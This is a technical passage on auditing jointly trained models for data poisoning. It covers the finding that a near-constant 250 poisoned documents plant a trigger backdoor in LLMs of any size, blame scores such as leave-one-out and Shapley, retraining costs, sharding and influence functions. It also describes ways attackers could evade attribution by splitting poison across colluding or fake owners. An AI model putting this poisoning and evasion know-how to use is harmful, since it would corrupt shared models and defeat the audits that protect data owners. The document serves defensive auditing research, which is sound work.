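An auditor with hundreds of owners can't safely skip the smallest, because even a tiny share of the data can poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in that text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including some variations in the amount of text and three random seeds for each set-up.

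The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

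An owner's share of the data is very weak evidence of whether it could have caused an attack. An owner that supplied less than two millionths of the text may still have supplied all the poison. A small owner acting alone is the easiest case for leave-one-out, because removing its data removes the whole attack and almost nothing else.

Small owners acting together are much harder to catch. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for the attack, ten owners with 28 each could escape detection by leave-one-out, because removing any one owner still leaves 252. A larger consortium offers little protection, since adding clean data hardly raises the number of poisoned documents the attack needs.

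These numbers come from simple attacks. Anthropic describes the behaviours as low-stakes, and more complicated behaviours may need more poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive fine-tuning, though in a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

They also found that packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each less effective, and they suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, an attack's success in federated learning may depend mainly on how many rounds included poison. That would fit Lian and colleagues' finding that one attacker contributing four times did nearly as well as four attackers.

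### Two scores that take groups into account

Leave-one-out asks what each hospital adds when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages what a hospital adds over every possible group of the others. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained only on the hospitals in group $S$ makes the error, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ hospitals forming the set $N$, hospital $i$'s value is

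$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights make $\phi_i$ the probability that adding hospital $i$ makes the attack work when the hospitals are added one at a time in random order. The attack starts working when the first of A and B is added if 100 poisoned scans are enough, or when the second is added if it needs 200. A is as likely to be added before B as after it, so each gets 1/2 in both cases, and the other eight hospitals get 0.

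*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. The argument for this method is that it is the only one that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group (efficiency), and interchangeable members must get equal shares. Someone who contributes more to the blame of every group in one situation than in another must also get more personal blame in the first situation (strong monotonicity).

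Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different approach. They start from elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote decided the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote did, yet it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible. Their degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this person's choice became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 election $k$ is 0, and each supporter has a responsibility of 1.

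In the hospital example, a change means removing another owner's data. If 100 poisoned scans are enough for the attack, A becomes decisive only after B's data is removed, so $k$ is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. If the attack needs 200, A is already decisive, so $k$ is 0 and A's responsibility is 1. B's responsibility is the same as A's in both cases.

| Method | Score of A, and of B, if 100 suffice | Score of A, and of B, if the attack needs 200 |
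|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

People's judgements of responsibility seem closer to Chockler and Halpern's measure than to leave-one-out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes an experiment in which people judged how responsible individuals were for their group's result in a counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without the individual.

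### Which score an auditor needs

Both repairs identify everyone who supplied working poison in the example, since A and B score above zero under each and the innocent hospitals score zero. The degree of responsibility is more useful for deciding what to do next. A score of 1 means that removing this hospital's data is enough to stop the attack, whereas a score of 1/2 means that the consortium must also remove another hospital's data. The Shapley value can't distinguish these situations, but its shares add up to the whole, which matters if the consortium wants to divide the cost of the damage among the guilty hospitals.

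Neither the Shapley value nor the responsibility score measures how much poison a hospital held. Suppose hospitals A and B hold 150 poisoned scans each, C holds 50, and the attack needs 200. Any two of them hold enough, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3 and a responsibility of 1/2, although C has only a third as much poison as A. Leave-one-out gives all three a score of 0.

Both scores also shrink as the number of guilty owners grows. If five hospitals each hold enough poison to carry out the attack alone, each gets 1/5 under either method. An attacker who can create fake owners could push every score below the consortium's cut-off for accusations, and lowering the cut-off would put more innocent hospitals at risk of being accused because of seed noise.

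The Shapley value has another weakness besides requiring up to 1,024 models for ten hospitals. Many of those models are trained on scans from only one or two hospitals. They will misread many tumours because they were trained on too few, and the average includes those mistakes along with the ones the poison caused. The degree of responsibility can often avoid such small groups, because the search can start from the full consortium and remove as few hospitals as possible. I'd be wary of either score without checking which groups of hospitals it was based on.

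Timing can matter as well. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, in federated learning, A's poison may have already created the backdoor when B joins with the same poison. Retraining without A and retraining without B may then give identical results, which cannot show whose poison created the backdoor in the original run, though a record of that run might.

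Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone could have expected beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A hospital with a responsibility of 1 might deserve little blame if an outsider planted the poison, or a lot if it had ignored warnings about its security.

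## What retraining for every owner costs

Leaving out each of the ten hospitals once costs nine times as much as training the original model. Write $C$ for the cost of one training run on all the data, $n_i$ for the number of examples that owner $i$ supplied and $N$ for the total. If cost is proportional to the amount of data, a run without owner $i$ costs $C(1-n_i/N)$. The shares $n_i/N$ add up to 1, so leaving out each of $m$ owners costs

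$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} C\left(1-\frac{n_i}{N}\right) = (m-1)\,C.$$

The total is the same whether the hospitals are equal in size or one of them holds most of the scans.

Counting how many times the auditor trains on each scan gives the same answer, and it also works for larger groups. Each hospital's scans go into nine of the ten retrained models, so retraining takes $9C$. If the auditor leaves out each pair of hospitals in turn, there are 45 models, and each hospital's scans go into 36 of them, so retraining takes $36C$. Leaving out each group of three takes $84C$. The 1,024 models for the Shapley value take $512C$, because each hospital belongs to half of the groups.

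The assumption that training time is proportional to the amount of data holds up well in ordinary training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, timed training as they varied the amount of data in steps of 10% of the dataset, and found that the time grew linearly. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Reveals the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, prefer to give every model the same number of training steps. Each retraining then takes a full $C$, so the ten runs take $10C$ and the 45 pairs take $45C$.

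Seed noise multiplies these figures. Training $R$ models on the full data and $R$ without each owner costs

$$RC + R(m-1)C = RmC.$$

Tracing a strong backdoor takes two or three runs per model, so retraining for each of ten hospitals takes $20C$ or $30C$. Detecting an effect equal to the noise takes 18 runs per model, or $180C$ in total.

The auditor has to retrain the models only once, because they don't depend on the incident. When a second misread scan turns up, the auditor runs it through the ten stored models and compares their answers. This is quick even in MPC. With ten stored models on CIFAR-10 and a protocol that tolerates cheating servers, Rose and colleagues measured 27 seconds on a local network. It took 73 minutes when they simulated servers far apart, because messages travel more slowly. The stored models remain useful until the consortium updates the main model. A consortium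 that updates it every month would have to repeat the $9C$ of retraining every month, or wait until an incident to do it and hope that all the data is still there.

Whether $9C$ is practical depends on $C$. Small image classifiers take so little compute that Vary and colleagues could train thousands of them just to measure seed noise. For language models, Isonuma and Titov call leaving out each dataset "prohibitively expensive". They did it for eight text collections, but only to check the accuracy of a method that needs less compute, and only with a model of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

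### Training on data that nobody can read

Encryption can make auditing even a small model slow. Rose and colleagues measured an audit in MPC for ten owners who had trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The audit used approximate unlearning, which briefly trains the model further so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen an owner's data. Preparing all ten models took 696 hours with a protocol that is secure only if the servers follow the rules, and 2,734 hours with one that stays secure if a server cheats.

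Rose and colleagues did not time exact retraining, but their figures allow two estimates. They describe the unlearning as requiring about as much computation as a full training run, so nine runs would take about nine times as long. A more careful estimate counts passes through the data. Unlearning took five passes for each of ten owners, or 50 in all, while the original training took 30. If every pass takes equally long, one training run takes 30/50 of the measured unlearning time.

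| | Servers follow the protocol | Servers may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Measured: unlearning all ten owners | 696 hours | 2,734 hours |
| Estimate: nine runs, each as long as the unlearning | 6,260 hours | 24,600 hours |
| Estimate: nine runs, scaled by passes | 3,760 hours | 14,760 hours |

The estimates range from five months to nearly three years for one seed. The retrainings don't depend on each other, so a consortium with ten sets of servers it trusts could run them in parallel and finish in two to four weeks, but it would still pay for the same amount of computing.

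Without encryption, ResNet-18 can train for thirty passes through CIFAR-10 in well under an hour on one modern graphics card. An auditor allowed to see the data could therefore leave out each of the ten owners in turn within a day, and repeat the test with new seeds the next day. For a model of this size, the privacy protection accounts for nearly all of the computing time.

Other published timings show how much training time depends on the model. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a small model that detects a few cells that indicate disease in a patient's sample. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a digit classifier on 4,800 images with homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers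 without help from other servers. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, used MPC to train a variant of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and to fine-tune the language model BERT on 2,500 examples. *CryptoTrain* (2024) presents a faster system for encrypted training and tests AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

| Model | One run | Leaving out each of ten owners (estimate) |
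|---|---|---|
| Rare-cell detector | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Digit classifier, homomorphic encryption | 49 minutes | 7 hours |
| AlexNet variant on CIFAR-10 | 15 hours | 6 days |
| BERT, 2,500 examples | 5.4 days | 49 days |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (estimate) | 17–29 days | 157–261 days |
| AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet | 71 days | 639 days |

Exact retraining is therefore practical for some encrypted models. Clinics that jointly trained the rare-cell detector could spend an afternoon retraining it without each clinic in turn, or repeat the whole process ten times in little more than a day. A slower connection between the servers would roughly double the time, since cutting the bandwidth from 5 to 1 gigabit per second lengthened one run from 20 to 45 minutes.

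Training time depends heavily on the choice of network. Lycklama and colleagues trained their AlexNet variant in at most a twenty-fifth of the time estimated for Rose and colleagues' ResNet-18, using the same images and the same type of rented machine. A consortium that expects to need audits has a good reason to choose the simpler network if it is accurate enough.

Encrypted training is also getting faster. *CryptoTrain* cut the time to train a small network on CIFAR-10 to 15.7 hours, from 83.7 with an earlier MPC system. Mihara moved the arithmetic from an ordinary processor to a graphics card, which cut 100 training steps with the same software from about four hours to five minutes. A similar gain in MPC would cut nine ResNet-18 runs from months to days, but Mihara's model was much smaller than ResNet-18, and a graphics card does not speed up the exchange of messages between MPC servers.

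### Why federated retraining is hard even when computing is cheap

In federated learning, the hospitals do the training themselves, so the auditor needs their cooperation to retrain. Each retraining repeats every round of the original training, and each hospital has to take part in nine retrainings. The data traffic is manageable. ResNet-18's parameters take up about 45 megabytes, so a hospital would download and upload a total of 4.5 gigabytes over 50 rounds, or about 40 gigabytes for all nine retrainings. Getting ten hospitals to keep their machines and old scans available for months is harder.

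If one hospital has left the group or deleted its scans, the auditor can no longer reproduce the original model. The auditor's best option is to train a new baseline on the scans from the remaining nine. If the error disappears, the auditor can suspect the missing hospital, and if it persists, the test can continue among the nine. If two hospitals were missing and the error disappeared, the auditor could not tell which of them had caused it.

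The server cannot avoid retraining by keeping every update and averaging them again without the suspect's, because this does not give the retrained model. Each hospital computes its update from the current shared model, which already contains the suspect's contribution after the first round. Without the suspect, hospital 2 would have started round 2 from a different model and sent a different update, which only hospital 2 can compute.

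Retraining also lets the attacker take part in the audit. Suppose hospital 7 is guilty and the auditor is testing hospital 4. If hospital 7 trains on clean data this time, the model trained without hospital 4 won't have the error, and hospital 4 will look guilty. The auditor could protect against this by repeating the full-data run, where hospital 7 would have to use its poison again to keep the blame on hospital 4. But if hospital 7 knows which run is which, it can poison the full-data run and use clean data in the other.

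Lycklama and colleagues' MPC system addresses this by having each owner publish a short cryptographic commitment to its dataset at training time. The commitment reveals nothing about the scans, but it lets the servers check during the audit that the owner has entered exactly the same ones. For the AlexNet variant, these checks added about four minutes to 15 hours of training. The owners still have to supply their data again for the audit, because the system does not keep the servers or their shares of the data between training and audit. Lycklama and colleagues consider it impractical to maintain so much secret data for years.

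In federated systems on phones, the server trains with a random sample of owners in each round. If the auditor removes one phone and draws new samples, the other phones take part in different rounds, which adds seed noise to the comparison. Keeping the original schedule and leaving the removed phone's places empty works better. The two runs are then identical until the round in which that phone first took part, so the auditor can start retraining from the copy of the model saved just before that round.

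Testing a phone that never took part requires no retraining. With a million phones, 1,000 of them in each round and 1,000 rounds, a phone has a 0.999 chance of missing any one round and a $0.999^{1000}$ chance, about 37%, of missing all of them. That rules out about 370,000 phones but leaves about 630,000, each of which needs a partial retraining with the help of thousands of other people's phones. Nobody can leave out owners one at a time at this scale. This saving doesn't help with the ten hospitals, because all of them take part from the first round.

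### Finding one culprit by halves

If one of ten equal hospitals holds all the poison, the auditor can find it in at most four runs. The auditor first retrains without hospitals 1 to 5. If the error disappears, the poisoned hospital is among those five, and otherwise it is among the other five. Each later run leaves out about half of the remaining suspects and includes every other hospital, until one suspect is left. This takes at most $3.1C$, compared with $9C$ for leaving out each hospital in turn.

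The saving grows quickly with the number of owners. When $m$ is a power of two, the search takes $\log_2 m$ runs and costs

$$\left(\log_2 m - 1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)C.$$

For 1,024 owners that is ten runs and about $9C$, while leaving out each owner would cost $1{,}023C$.

Each run in this search depends on the result of the one before, so the auditor can't do the runs in parallel and has to start a new search for each incident. A fixed plan avoids both problems. The auditor numbers the hospitals from 1 to 10 in binary, then trains one model for each digit position, leaving out the hospitals that have a 1 in that position.

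| Run | Hospitals left out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.5C |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 | 0.5C |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.6C |
| 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 0.7C |

Every hospital is missing from a different combination of runs. If the error disappears in runs 1 and 2 but not in 3 and 4, hospital 3 caused it. If it never disappears, no single hospital caused it. Training all four models takes $2.3C$, and the auditor can reuse them for later incidents.

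If more than one hospital holds poison, the plan can lead the auditor to accuse an innocent one. Suppose hospitals 3 and 5 each hold enough poison on their own for the attack to work. The error then disappears only in run 1, which leaves out both, and that is the pattern expected if hospital 1 were guilty. If the attack instead needs the poison from both, it fails in runs 1, 2 and 3, the pattern expected for hospital 7. The auditor can guard against this with one more run that leaves out only the accused hospital. In both examples the error would remain, so the auditor would know the accusation was wrong but not who was guilty.

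Removing half of the data also weakens the model in general, so the auditor needs a run with a random half of all the scans removed, the same check as for a very large owner. Each run's result must also be clear despite seed noise. If each of the four results has a 95% chance of being right, all four are right only 81% of the time. The method is a good first step against a strong backdoor with a single source, especially with hundreds of owners, but the auditor still needs the confirming run to check its result.

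### Splitting the training into shards

The remaining ways to reduce computation must be chosen before training. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) for companies that have to delete people's data on request. The company divides its data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To classify an input, it runs all the models on it and takes the most common answer. When someone withdraws their data, the company only has to retrain the model for that person's shard.

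For an audit, all of an owner's data should go into one shard. Suppose there are $S$ shards with $m/S$ owners in each. By the same argument as for the whole consortium, retraining a shard's model without each of its owners in turn takes $(m/S-1)$ times as much compute as training it once. Training all the shard models once takes compute $C$ in total, so leaving out every owner in turn takes $(m/S-1)C$.

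| Shards | Hospitals in each | Cost of leaving out every hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9C |
| 2 | 5 | 4C |
| 5 | 2 | C |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Slicing reduces the work a little more. Within a shard, training starts on the first slice of the data and adds the others one at a time, and the company saves a copy of the model before each addition. If the data to be removed is in the last slice, training can restart from the last copy, but data in the first slice still requires a complete retraining. With $R$ slices, Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that an average removal takes $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3R}$ of the full work. That is 70% for ten slices, and it stays above two thirds however many slices there are.

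Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on two simple tasks, one with shopping records and one with photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object and about 1,300 images of each, accuracy fell by 19.45 points with 20 shards, even though they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Each shard had only about 64 images of each kind. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points on average.

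Starting from a model already trained on public data helps more. When Bourtoule and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels, splitting the data into ten shards lowered accuracy by about 4 points. That is encouraging for the hospitals, which have only two labels and could start from a public image model.

However, these results come from shards that Bourtoule and colleagues filled at random. Random shards don't help when leaving out a hospital, because its scans would be in all of them and every model would need retraining. If each hospital's scans are kept in one shard, only that shard's model needs retraining, but one shard might then contain mostly scans of children and another mostly scans of cancer patients. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns that SISA's accuracy tends to be notably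 low when the shards differ like this. An audit would therefore probably lose more accuracy than these results show.

The same trade-off affects a defence against poisoning that also trains many models and lets them vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that assigns each training example to a model by a hash, a fixed formula that turns the example into a number, so each example can influence only one vote. For at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images, the method guarantees that adding or removing up to nine training examples cannot change the answer, but a hospital might supply thousands of scans. The hash spreads an owner's examples over all the models, so leaving out each owner in turn still takes $(m-1)C$ of computation.

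### One model per owner

If each shard holds one hospital's data, leaving out a hospital requires no retraining. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) applies this principle to MPC. Each owner trains a model on its own data, without encryption, and sends the servers shares of the finished model, along with a small validation set that it kept out of training. The servers test every model on the combined validation sets and discard any that score too low. The remaining models vote on each new input. Only the testing and voting take place in MPC.

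The servers leave out a hospital by dropping its vote and repeating the accuracy test without its validation set. The result is exact because no hospital's data affected another hospital's model. The auditor can also try all 1,024 groups of hospitals by recounting votes, so even the Shapley value takes almost no computation.

The method also makes attacks much harder. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained one joint model on pictures of clothing in the usual way, poisoned data from one owner out of ten could make a backdoor work every time, but the backdoor never worked when they used voting. An attack on chosen images was harder to stop when the honest models were already unsure about those images, and it still succeeded 32% of the time.

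The voting system also trained faster. With four servers, one of which might cheat, it needed six minutes on the servers, while ten passes of joint training in MPC would have taken nearly four hours. But each prediction takes longer, because the servers have to run every owner's model. For the clothing pictures, the time per prediction rose from 3.5 to 26 milliseconds.

On the clothing pictures, the vote was about 84% accurate, the same as joint training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 62.8%, compared with 65% for a model trained on everyone's data. This small gap may make the method look better than it is, because the owners' models and the joint model were all made by training only the last layer of the same public model. A network trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 can exceed 90%, so a consortium with enough data to train a whole network could lose much more accuracy by training separate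 models.

The main difficulty is again that owners' data differ. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they made the owners' data less alike, and in the most extreme case it was too low to be useful. If only one hospital has scans labelled "cyst", the other nine hospitals' models never learn that label, so they will outvote the first hospital's model on every cyst.

The votes also tell an auditor how many hospitals must have been involved. Let $c_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $c_2$ the number for the runner-up. Poisoning up to

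$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1-c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

owners could not have changed the result, because changing one vote narrows the gap by at most two. If the models misread the tumour scan by eight votes to two, $t$ is 2. Either at least three hospitals had poisoned models, or the scan was simply hard to read.

In that case leave-one-out gives every hospital a score of 0, since dropping any one vote leaves the wrong answer far ahead. The auditor can instead have the servers reveal the ten votes, which identifies every hospital whose model made the error, including those that share the same poison. But an honest hospital's model can also be wrong. On CIFAR-10, a single owner's model classified only 54% of the test images correctly, so a wrong vote there would be very weak evidence of poisoning. The auditor would need to test each suspect model further, for example by measuring how often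 the suspected trigger makes it give a wrong answer.

None of this helps a consortium that has already trained a joint model. That consortium can only retrain or search by halves. A new consortium could try voting first, as Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, because the local models take little time to train and the hospitals can use their combined validation sets to check whether the vote is accurate enough. If it isn't, they can still train a joint model, but an exact audit of it will take at least $9C$.

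## Calculating the effect of removal from gradients and curvature

An influence function estimates how a model would change without one hospital's data, using only the finished model and the training data. The auditor calculates how far the best parameters would move if training gave that hospital's scans slightly less weight, then assumes the parameters would keep moving at the same rate as the weight fell to zero. Statisticians introduced the method in the 1970s, and it works well for simple models. It's less reliable for deep networks and for owners who supplied a large share of the data, and an audit of the ten hospitals involves both.

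### From a small change in weight to full removal

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $N$ training examples. Suppose the auditor changes the weight of hospital $i$'s examples by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in D} \ell(z,\theta) + \epsilon \sum_{z \in D_i} \ell(z,\theta) \right\}.$$

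At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original training problem. Each example has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the hospital's examples.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the lowest point of the loss every slope is zero. Changing $\epsilon$ disturbs this balance, and the parameters have to move until the slopes are zero again. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

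$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \sum_{z \in D_i} g_z = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\sum_{z \in D_i} g_z.$$

Going from $\epsilon = 0$ to $-1/N$ at this constant rate gives the estimate

$$\theta(D \setminus D_i) - \theta(D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z \in D_i} g_z.$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at the finished model, so the sum measures how strongly the hospital's data pulls on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull produces a larger change in directions where the loss is flatter.

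To estimate the effect on the incident, the auditor multiplies the movement of each parameter by the slope of $f$ for that parameter and adds up the results:

$$I_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{z \in D_i} g_z.$$

Heo and colleagues point out that this formula makes two linear approximations. The first is that the parameters move at a constant rate, and the second is that $f$ changes at a constant rate as they move. Either approximation can be inaccurate even when the other is accurate.

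### What the formula gives for the mean of 30 numbers

In the earlier example with 30 numbers, owner C's ten 3s raise the mean from 0 to 1. If the loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2/2$, the mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss. The gradient for each 3 is $1 - 3 = -2$, the ten gradients add up to −20, and the curvature is 1. The influence function predicts that removing the 3s will shift the mean by −20/30, or about −0.67, but the true shift is −1.

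The error comes from using the wrong curvature. Once C's numbers are gone, only 20 of the 30 terms in the loss remain, so the curvature is 20/30 and the same pull moves the mean further. A Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data:

$$\frac{-20/30}{20/30} = -1.$$

This is exact because the loss is quadratic, which means that its curvature stays the same as the parameter moves.

For an owner with $k$ of the $N$ numbers, the influence function recovers a fraction $1 - k/N$ of the true shift. Adding up the effects of removing each number separately gives almost the same result. The auditor could correct for this error if it depended only on the owner's share of the data, but an owner's share of the curvature can be much larger than its share of the data.

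### Why the estimate can miss most of a backdoor

The earlier model of a trigger shows how large the error can get. In that model, a classifier trained on 300 poisoned scans learns to add $w$ to the log-odds of "clear" when the trigger is present, and a penalty discourages large values of $w$. With a penalty of 1, training on all the scans gives $w = 6.77$. As before, hospitals A and B each hold 150 of the poisoned scans.

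| Data removed | True change in $w$ | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −0.62 | −0.44 | −0.79 |
| A and B | −6.77 | −0.89 | −6.77 |

Removing both hospitals destroys the backdoor, and the probability of "clear" falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The influence function predicts a drop only to 0.95. The same numbers apply if one hospital holds all 300 scans, so the estimate can fail even for a single culprit whom exact leave-one-out would easily identify.

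The poisoned scans have small gradients because the model already fits them well. They also supply nearly all the curvature for this parameter, 6.6 of 7.6, and the penalty supplies the rest. The influence function divides by the full 7.6, although only 1.0 would remain after removal, so it recovers 13% of the effect. A weaker penalty makes the estimate worse, because the backdoor grows stronger but the predicted change in $w$ never gets much beyond −1.

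The ranking may still be right, because the other eight hospitals have no scans with the trigger and their scores in this model are therefore zero. In a real network, their scores would vary for other reasons, and the culprit's score, being several times too small, might not stand out.

The Newton step is exact for the pair because only the quadratic penalty remains. For A alone it overshoots, since the curvature changes as $w$ falls. Newton steps also take more computation than influence functions. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that an influence function can reuse one inverse Hessian for every group of examples, while a Newton step needs a new one for each group. That rules out Newton steps for thousands of groups, but ten hospitals need only ten inverses, which is feasible for a small model.

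Rubinstein and Hopkins also worked out how the errors grow in logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. Let $k$ be the number of removed examples and $d$ the number of parameters. For random removals, ignoring constants and logarithms, the Newton step's error grows like $kd/N^2$. The gap between the two estimates is larger by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{k/d} + \sqrt{d/k}.$$

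When a model has 100 times as many parameters as there are removed examples, the gap between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step's is about ten times the Newton step's error, so using the Newton step would avoid nearly all of the influence function's error.

But an attacker doesn't choose its data at random. For the worst set of examples, once $k$ exceeds $d$, both the Newton step's error and the gap can grow like $(k/N)^2$, the square of the owner's share. The proof also assumes that $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$, which is about 224 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. A hospital with 5,000 images is far above that limit, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no sudden change there.

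### A cheaper correction for curvature

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this means multiplying each example's estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the share of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. This requires no new matrix inversion.

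They tested the method on five tasks, including telling dogs from fish and spam from ordinary email, using logistic regression on features such as those extracted by an existing network. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, sometimes at random and sometimes in clusters of similar examples. The rescaled estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while the standard ones were usually too small. On photographs of cats and dogs, the standard estimates also ranked some groups in the wrong order.

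They also ran a small poisoning test, adding one mislabelled picture of a car or truck to the training data and estimating the effect of removing it. The rescaled estimate was again much closer to the true effect. A single odd example can supply much of the curvature in its own direction, and the correction handles that case.

Rescaling changes the prediction for a whole set of 300 scans with the same trigger only from −0.889 to −0.892, because each scan supplies about 0.3% of the curvature. The method's accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples affect mostly different directions, but copies of one trigger all affect the same direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

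Their later paper adds a second factor, $N/(N-k)$, to account for the smaller dataset left after removal. For the mean of 30 numbers, the first correction gives −0.69 and both together give −1.03, close to the true −1. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed random examples from a set of film reviews, the estimate with both corrections was about as accurate as a Newton step. But if poisoned scans make up 1% of the data, the second factor raises the estimated effect of removing them by only 1%, and the estimate still omits most of the backdoor's effect.

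### Interactions between examples

The standard formula adds up gradients, so its estimate for two hospitals is the sum of its estimates for each. In the trigger example, removing both A and B actually has 11 times the effect of removing A alone, but the influence function can predict only twice the effect. The two rescaled versions also add up single examples, except that the second factor adjusts for the size of the group.

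Heo and colleagues improve the second straight-line approximation by including the curvature of $f$. Write $\delta$ for the estimated shift in the parameters and $H_f$ for the Hessian of $f$. Their estimate is

$$I_i \approx \nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{z \in D_i} g_z.$$

$\delta$ is a sum over examples, so multiplying it by itself produces a term for every pair of examples. If $f$ curves upwards, as a loss usually does, the term is positive when the two examples move the parameters in the same direction and negative when they move them in opposite directions.

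In the mean example with a correct answer of 3, removing owner C raises the squared error by 5. The standard formula estimates an increase of 2.67, and adding the interaction term of 0.44 brings the estimate to 3.11. With the true shift of −1 instead of −0.67, the formula with the interaction term would give exactly 5, so the remaining error comes entirely from the first approximation, the estimate of the shift.

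To test the method, Heo and colleagues retrained six combinations of dataset and model without groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time. They used logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, the same kind of network on pictures of clothing and two numerical datasets, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They compared the estimated and true changes in average test loss by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The standard formula's correlation ranged from strong on digits to almost zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six, raising it by up to 0.67.

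Those are large gains, but the test differs from an audit in two ways. The 400 images were less than 1% of CIFAR-10, whereas a hospital might hold 10% of the scans. The target was also the average loss on many inputs instead of the loss on one misread scan.

For a shared backdoor, the interaction term can move the estimate in the wrong direction. When A and B both push the model towards "clear", the term for their scans is positive, which slightly shrinks the predicted benefit of removing both, although the true benefit is much larger than the sum of the separate ones. The term captures how the two pushes combine in their effect on the incident, but not how B's scans hold the parameter in place when A's are gone, because that depends on the curvature of the training loss.

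### The dispute over deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Logistic regression with a penalty satisfies both conditions. Deep networks usually don't, because training stops before the minimum and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. $H^{-1}$ may not exist in that case. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with an approximation that never curves downwards and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

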